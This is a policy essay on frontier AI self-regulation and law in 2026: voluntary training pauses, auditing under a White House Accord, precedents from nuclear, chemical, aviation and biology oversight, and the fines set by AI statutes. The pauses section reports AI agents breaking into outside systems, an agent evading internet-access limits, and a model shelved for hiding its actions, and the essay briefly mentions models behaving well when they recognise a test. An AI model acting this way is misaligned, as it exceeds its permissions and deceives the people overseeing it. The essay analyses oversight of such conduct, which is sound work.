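External auditing could still be an improvement. An auditor with enough access could examine what Wang and colleagues could not see, such as how a company protects its model weights. The audit's value will depend on that access and on the auditor's independence. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Schuett, who argues that the high cost of a pause tempts developers to comply only superficially with their own commitments. A company that would lose billions of dollars by delaying a model has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

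On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies and set dates for some of these steps. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls, all by 31 December. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on board committees is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by that date to review compliance.

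The Accord's dates make it easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the companies have agreed on minimum standards for the controls being audited. The Accord sets no deadline for fixing faults or publishing audits, so a company could meet every date without the public learning whether its controls work.

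## What have developers held back when no law required it?

While developers were weakening their written promises to halt, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026 without a statute ordering them to, and both said it was costly. These decisions are the best evidence so far for relying on developers' choices rather than on laws.

| When (2026) | Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | Duration | Did rivals match it? | Were officials pressing for it? |
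|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, apart from a limited release of Mythos Preview in April | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public | Part of its lead | Four months | Not known | Not known |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | Its agents' break-in at another company | Training time | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Anthropic also paused some training | Not known |
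| Summer | Anthropic paused riskier training and some security tests | Its models' entry into outside systems | Training and testing time | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training | Not known |
| September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Faster progress and the summer's break-ins | Some secrecy | Ongoing | OpenAI made the same promise | Trump rejected a slowdown |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got around limits on its internet access | Training time | Open-ended | OpenAI said it didn't know rivals' standards | Trump rejected a slowdown |
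| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised behaviour | A release planned for October | Open-ended | Not known | Trump rejected a slowdown |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next model and adopted a 14-day wait | Precaution, by its own account | At least six weeks of training | Until January or later; the wait applies to each new frontier model | No matching delay known | Democrats were preparing restrictions, which Trump resisted |

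### Stopping before harm and after it

In the summer of 2026 developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI reported a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed their own cases by 18 September. Google's cases dated from May, and it disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Sanger points out that the companies discovered virtually all such cases after they had happened. None of these was a catastrophe, but a more capable agent that ignored its limits could do far more damage.

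OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work afterwards. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks it had also stopped using the riskier environments in which those models practise tasks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

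On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported this as the reason for OpenAI's second pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

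The companies reacted much faster than a legislature could have. But the first pause did not prevent a second incident, and both companies were responding to harm their agents had already done. Waiting for harm before acting is reasonable for small failures but would be useless after a failure that killed millions of people or left nobody able to turn the system off.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence of foresight. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months. This was an incomplete safeguard, because an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic.

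OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the summer's break-ins but before releasing it to the public. Sanger writes that the model had shown high levels of what OpenAI called deception, which meant covering up its actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Sanger describes an end to work on the model, but Reuters reported only that OpenAI had shelved the public release. The difference matters because a company can still use an unreleased model internally.

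### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the clearest case of a developer postponing training before anything had gone wrong with the model. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and that it had not done so in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. The extra time had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It paused those releases because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

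The company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This may matter more than the six-week delay, because a delay makes a model safer only if people use the time to work on safety.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be almost half of Anthropic's lead. But Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research, which continued during the delay, would recover some of the lost time.

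The same amount of time also brings more progress than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, six weeks brings as much progress as 12 weeks did the year before, or as much as about 8 to 18 weeks did across METR's range. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

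The 14-day wait addresses this effect. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without human guidance.

Amodei also recommended that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer finishes a frontier model every 90 days, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which the developer can use each new model to speed up work on its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Anthropic's rule therefore covers only a small part of the period Amodei thinks the law should cover. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason to choose a shorter wait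 than it would accept if every company had to wait.

### How much can outsiders verify?

Customers can tell that a company has not released a model, but not when it meant to start training one. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January.

The one independent reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic had already reported it to investors. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably rescheduled something. A binding rule written to protect investors therefore made a voluntary safety measure more believable.

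The 14-day wait has no similar support. Anthropic itself decides whether a project counts as capabilities research or exempt safety research, and the same project can easily be both. Amodei suggested an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he named nobody to verify the wait or publish a record of how staff used the model.

Embedded evaluators could fill that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in capabilities and committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. They would have continuing, employee-like access, verify that the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would also examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products.

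By then METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August. Its finding that development had accelerated shows that outsiders can learn something important when a company gives them access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz extends his criticism of OpenAI's evaluator agreements to Anthropic. He attributes the limits on access partly to both companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, a concern that even a company with nothing else to hide would have.

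OpenAI has also tried to make its progress visible by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that outsiders can't reproduce the figures because they come from tests on OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture some improvements in how models reason.

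In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They gave the September pause as an example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on developers being able to see what the others are doing. If Altman and Brockman are right, frontier developers may lack that visibility.

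### The cost in lead and revenue

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Amodei described Anthropic's postponed launches as "costly delays" and estimated that withholding Mythos lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled companies, which would have lost it sales. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies have an interest in appearing to have made a sacrifice.

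The revenue lost to a training delay is easy to exaggerate, because the company keeps selling its existing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, on 9 November. If the delayed model would have added $20 billion a year to sales, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion, less than 3% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. The loss would be much larger if customers switched to a rival during the delay and never came back.

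The decision did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This does not prove that investors welcomed the decision, because the stock was joining a set of global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors also already knew about a delay from the prospectus.

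The evidence shows that two rich companies will sometimes give up weeks or months of progress. It doesn't show that either would let a rival take the lead permanently. It also doesn't show what a developer short of money would do, because Anthropic announced its longest training delay just after the largest share offering on record.

### Why did they do it?

Direct orders don't explain the restraint in September well. Anthropic had suspended two models in June after a federal directive, but President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by refusing a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Trump was still calling reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX" in the week before he signed the White House Accord.

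Expected regulation is a better explanation for the November measures. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, several bills were circulating, and 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, as WPXI reports. A company in that position might restrain itself to head off a strict law or to gain influence over a mild one. Tech Trenches suspects Anthropic wanted influence, and argues that it could afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller company trying to catch up. But Amodei asked for a wait at least four times as long as the one his company had adopted, which would be odd if he were trying to avoid regulation.

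OpenAI and Anthropic presented the pauses as their own choices, but existing law also gave them reasons for caution. A developer whose agents have broken into other people's systems could face lawsuits, and another break-in after a warning would be harder to defend. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a pause could have been compulsory if a company's framework called for one.

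Some of the pressure to hold back came from developers' own employees. Alberto writes that Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic brought safety concerns to a wider audience shortly before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised, according to KTVU. Employees also pressed their companies in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Developers compete hard for researchers, so they have reason to listen to them.

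Amodei says this competition can spread voluntary safety practices beyond the company that adopted them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is, however, a chief executive describing his own strategy. Staff can also push the other way, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

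The available evidence doesn't show how much developers held back out of conscience and how much to protect their reputation, limit legal risk or keep good staff. A pause reduces risk equally well whatever the motive, but the motive affects whether the company will pause again. If developers held back partly because they expected Congress to act, then the prospect of a binding rule deserves some of the credit, and they may be less careful if a rule comes to seem less likely.

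### Where the other developers stopped short

Altman made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do much less about the risk that a model escapes control inside the company or is stolen from it.

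Meta, too, has voluntarily held back a product. Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. But he also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, which would protect a careful developer from losing ground.

OpenAI was willing to go further in principle. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman wrote in September that progress should be slower than it could be, though not stopped, and that companies should first do what they could by themselves. In their November essay, he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and said developers could raise those limits as safety techniques improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than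 people) than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Even willing companies may run into competition law, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

In February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned the value of making "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", The Next Web reports. Nine months later, the company announced a unilateral delay that its written policy did not require. But it alone will decide in January whether its security is good enough to begin training. Amodei wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

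## How has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

The record of AI developers' safety promises is still short, but companies and scientists in some other dangerous fields have policed themselves for decades. Their arrangements differed mainly in who checked the work and what happened to anyone who did it badly.

### Nuclear operators that grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and enforce standards of its own. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

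*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the federal commission on BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's methods in detail because the commission wanted the oil industry to set up something similar. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, using teams of about 20 people, many of them employees of other nuclear companies. Each team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulator exercises and looked at how people behaved as well as at the equipment.

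INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. Michael Morris, whose company ran one nuclear plant and dozens of other power plants, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but knew less about two of his coal-fired ones (Claims Journal, 2010).

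These executives had a reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at the worst one could ruin the whole industry. Rees calls them "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book, in which he draws on more than a hundred interviews and credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety. Operators also share liability for one another's accidents, as Reddy points out in an essay on insurance and AI.

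The industry's mutual insurance company added a financial incentive. It could see INPO's ratings and charged well-rated sites lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to prove that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance.

Peer pressure and insurance still failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO arranged more inspections and meetings and sent more letters, but the plant did not improve enough. Only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could close the plant, and in 1987 it ordered the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

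The industry's record did improve. It had fewer emergency shutdowns and did six times better than in the 1980s on one measure of workers' radiation exposure. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because federal regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the stronger rules and enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. The regulator also had failings. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants.

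Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because INPO keeps its grades secret. James Ellis, then INPO's president, listed confidentiality among the things that made it work, along with independence from its board, its members and the regulator. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when its board consists mainly of nuclear chief executives and the industry pays for the inspections.

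### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found that the codes emerged in industries the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the end of the 1990s.

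King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution without penalties for members that fell short. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Federal law required plants to report their toxic releases, so King and Lenox could add up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

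When the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began, its members were dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly. A stricter test, based on companies that joined or left during the period, found no significant effect, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly the same rate.

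King and Lenox attribute this to weak performers using membership to hide their poor performance. If outsiders can't see what members do, a dirty company can join, benefit from the code's reputation and change very little. The chemical industry was also protecting its reputation rather than a resource it used itself. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, but a trade association can protect its members by improving how people see them. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

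Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more completely. A more important limit for catastrophic risk is that the study measured routine pollution, because serious accidents were too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. In two papers published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined both pollution and accidents. They found that plants in the programme released more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while emissions harm the neighbours, so the code may have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

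A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had since replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system, and now required members to follow a security programme with outside verification. King believes that his research contributed to the reform. He writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

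### Airlines that report mistakes, and a manufacturer that checked itself

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential system that lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses before an accident happens. NASA collects the reports and removes the names, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Reporting is voluntary, but people do it partly because it protects them from penalties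 for breaking binding rules.

Voluntary practices in aviation have often become compulsory. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* notes that early airlines adopted technical standards through industry associations and that federal rules later built on them. Airlines began training crews on their own initiative in how to communicate, including how a junior pilot should challenge a captain. This training is now required for flight crews, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022). Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* puts an airline passenger's risk of death below 1 in 98 million and partly credits a joint industry-government team that studies shared data for hazards.

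The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator relying on the company it regulates. The rules are binding, since an aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. But the FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

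The rule required independent approval, but the FAA relied on Boeing for much of its information. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which gave the FAA more control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf. The act also commissioned outside experts to look for emerging hazards, and their findings appear in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

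### Biologists who stopped and waited for rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried about accidentally creating a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. No law backed the request, but scientists appear to have kept to it.

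In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

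The guidelines bound anyone who took NIH money. Martin Cline, a researcher in California, lost federal grants after he used recombinant DNA in patients abroad without approval. Companies could ignore the guidelines, and Congress considered several bills to cover companies but passed none. As experiments accumulated without the feared harm, the NIH relaxed the rules.

This is the closest precedent for a pause before any disaster, but conditions favoured it. The pause was short, it covered only some experiments, and nobody stood to lose billions of dollars. The scientists also largely set aside deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, though misuse is a large part of the catastrophic risk from AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found few examples of such self-governance, partly because governments developed many of the most dangerous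 technologies themselves.

### When companies act to head off a law

Fear of regulation can make an industry more careful, but it can also lead to precautions just good enough to stop a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model to find out when the public gains from this. It has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
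2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result determines how much more the companies must cut.
3. The companies produce and sell their goods.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the companies think. Suppose that if the companies had done nothing, a campaign would win a law giving the public 100 units of protection. For every 15 units the companies had already provided voluntarily, the law would add 14 fewer, so the total would rise by 1.

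| Cost of a campaign | Public's net gain from campaigning if companies have done nothing | Voluntary protection that prevents a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 102 |
| 30 | 70 | 75 |
| 60 | 40 | 43 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When a campaign costs the public 30, the companies can prevent it by offering 75. Campaigning would then raise the total to 105, but subtracting the cost leaves 75, so the public gains nothing by fighting. If the companies had done nothing and the public had campaigned, it would have ended up with 70. The companies avoid a stricter law and the expense of lobbying against it. If a campaign costs 100, the companies can safely do nothing. If it costs only 5, they would have to offer more than the law would have demanded, and they may prefer to fight.

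Maxwell and colleagues conclude that voluntary action that prevents a law leaves both companies and consumers better off, as long as it doesn't greatly weaken consumers' threat to campaign. They therefore favour letting companies coordinate their voluntary measures. They also warn that subsidising consumer campaigns can backfire, because companies that expect a law anyway may stop offering voluntary measures.

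When a campaign would cost 60, though, the public comes out 3 ahead only because it saves the cost of campaigning, and its protection falls from 100 to 43. People in other countries and later generations would save nothing and would be less safe. Even when the public does campaign, the model leaves it with less protection than would be best for everyone, because each person is tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

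The result also depends on voluntary measures being irreversible, like cleaner equipment that a company has installed. But a developer could publish a strict frontier safety framework while a bill is before Congress and weaken it after the bill dies. The public would then have to start campaigning again.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of law leads companies to regulate themselves. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose US releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule required the cuts. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that companies did more to limit releases where they expected more pressure. A new federal law also required companies to disclose their releases, so campaigners could find out who was polluting. But there are no figures from before disclosure began, so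 nobody can tell how much of the fall disclosure caused.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that voluntary agreements also exist where there is no strong threat of regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) mention that companies may want to encourage tighter standards that raise their rivals' costs. David Sacks accused Anthropic of a similar motive when he called its proposals regulatory capture.

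The oil spill commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that took the place of rules and failed. American power companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

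### What could carry over to AI

Frontier developers share some of the nuclear industry's advantages. There are few of them, they can afford good inspectors, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could inspect and grade its members, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does. It could also borrow staff from them, since few people elsewhere know enough to judge the work.

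But King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition among electricity companies, so one company could help another run its reactor more safely without losing much. An AI developer that lent its best engineers to a rival might lose its lead, and a visiting inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. The oil spill commission raised the same problem for offshore drilling.

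The larger difference is that AI companies have no regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom. Under the White House Accord, auditors may find a serious fault and report it to the board, but no American agency has a settled power to stop the company from training or using its models until it fixes the problem. Insurers are unlikely to make up for this. Reddy observes that once the possible damage is more than a company could pay, spending more on safety no longer lowers its expected costs. An insurer that covers only part of a catastrophe has the same weak incentive to demand more safety spending.

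Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They conclude from aviation and nuclear power that industry bodies can contribute to AI safety by using companies' expertise and resources. Most of their recommendations are for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators. Their examples show what industry bodies can achieve in industries that also have strong regulators. RAND, which studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, doubts that self-regulation is adequate for protecting AI models, because competition discourages it. It also warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small companies.

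Aviation's habit of sharing mistakes may be the easiest practice to copy. Gizmodo's article proposes a joint safety team for AI companies, which mostly work on safety separately and react to failures after they happen. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave developers plenty to share. Google disclosed its own cases months late and only after a newspaper asked. It might have reported them sooner under a confidential system that protected companies that reported promptly. Companies would have more reason to use such a system if concealing an incident carried a penalty.

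Small accidents help people prevent a large one only if the two are alike. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly reveals something about how a meltdown might begin. An agent that gets around limits on its internet access may reveal how a more capable one could escape. But a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce no reports.

Nuclear inspectors also work with a few reactor designs that change slowly, so what they learn at one plant helps at the next, and a visit every two years is enough. A developer that finished a frontier model every 90 days would train eight between inspections on that schedule, and the last might have abilities the inspectors had never tested for. After an air crash, investigators can usually work out what went wrong and manufacturers can change the next aircraft, but nobody could do that after an irreversible loss of human control.

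## What do binding rules demand of frontier developers?

Federal regulators could close Peach Bottom because a statute gave them that power. The frontier AI laws passed by the end of 2026 give officials much less power. They mostly require developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, follow what they have written, and report what goes wrong. Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, including one that would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve.

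### What four laws require

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
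| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Audits begin in 2028 |

Tam, in *United States*, also mentions a narrower Connecticut law, which deals with internal channels for reporting risks and with protection for whistleblowers.

The EU AI Act covers more models than California's SB 53. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act's duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

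SB 53 also leaves more to the developer than the European Act does. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Act requires them to assess and reduce those risks. A developer that accurately described a serious danger and did nothing about it would break the European law but might comply with the Californian one.

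In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that fills in details the Act leaves out. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

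*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The consensus is weaker on internal use. The European duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a model used only for a company's own research may fall outside them. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send a state office summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

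### How large are the fines?

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

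Two federal bills would set daily penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a maximum of $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

For comparison, a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day.

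| Rule | Maximum penalty | Compared with the developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes' worth |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About half an hour's worth |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days' worth |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | $10 million per violation per day | 7% for as long as one violation lasts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 15% for as long as the defiance lasts |

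The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, at $500 million a year. Fines can add up over many violations, and a finding that a company broke the law could drive away customers or help someone sue it. But if following its own framework delayed a model expected to add $20 billion a year to sales, each week of delay would cost the company about $385 million in sales. A $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that even if the company were certain to be caught, and a fine deters less when detection is unlikely.

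The European limit is large enough to affect such a decision. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so companies have had little time to learn how it will use that power.

### What have developers done differently?

The most visible response to the new laws is the publication of compliance documents. TensorFeed reports that OpenAI published a governance framework matched to SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and that Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Neither document is good evidence that the law made the company safer, because both companies had already published safety frameworks in 2023. A better test would be whether companies that had ignored their promise in Seoul to write a framework finally wrote one once a law required it.

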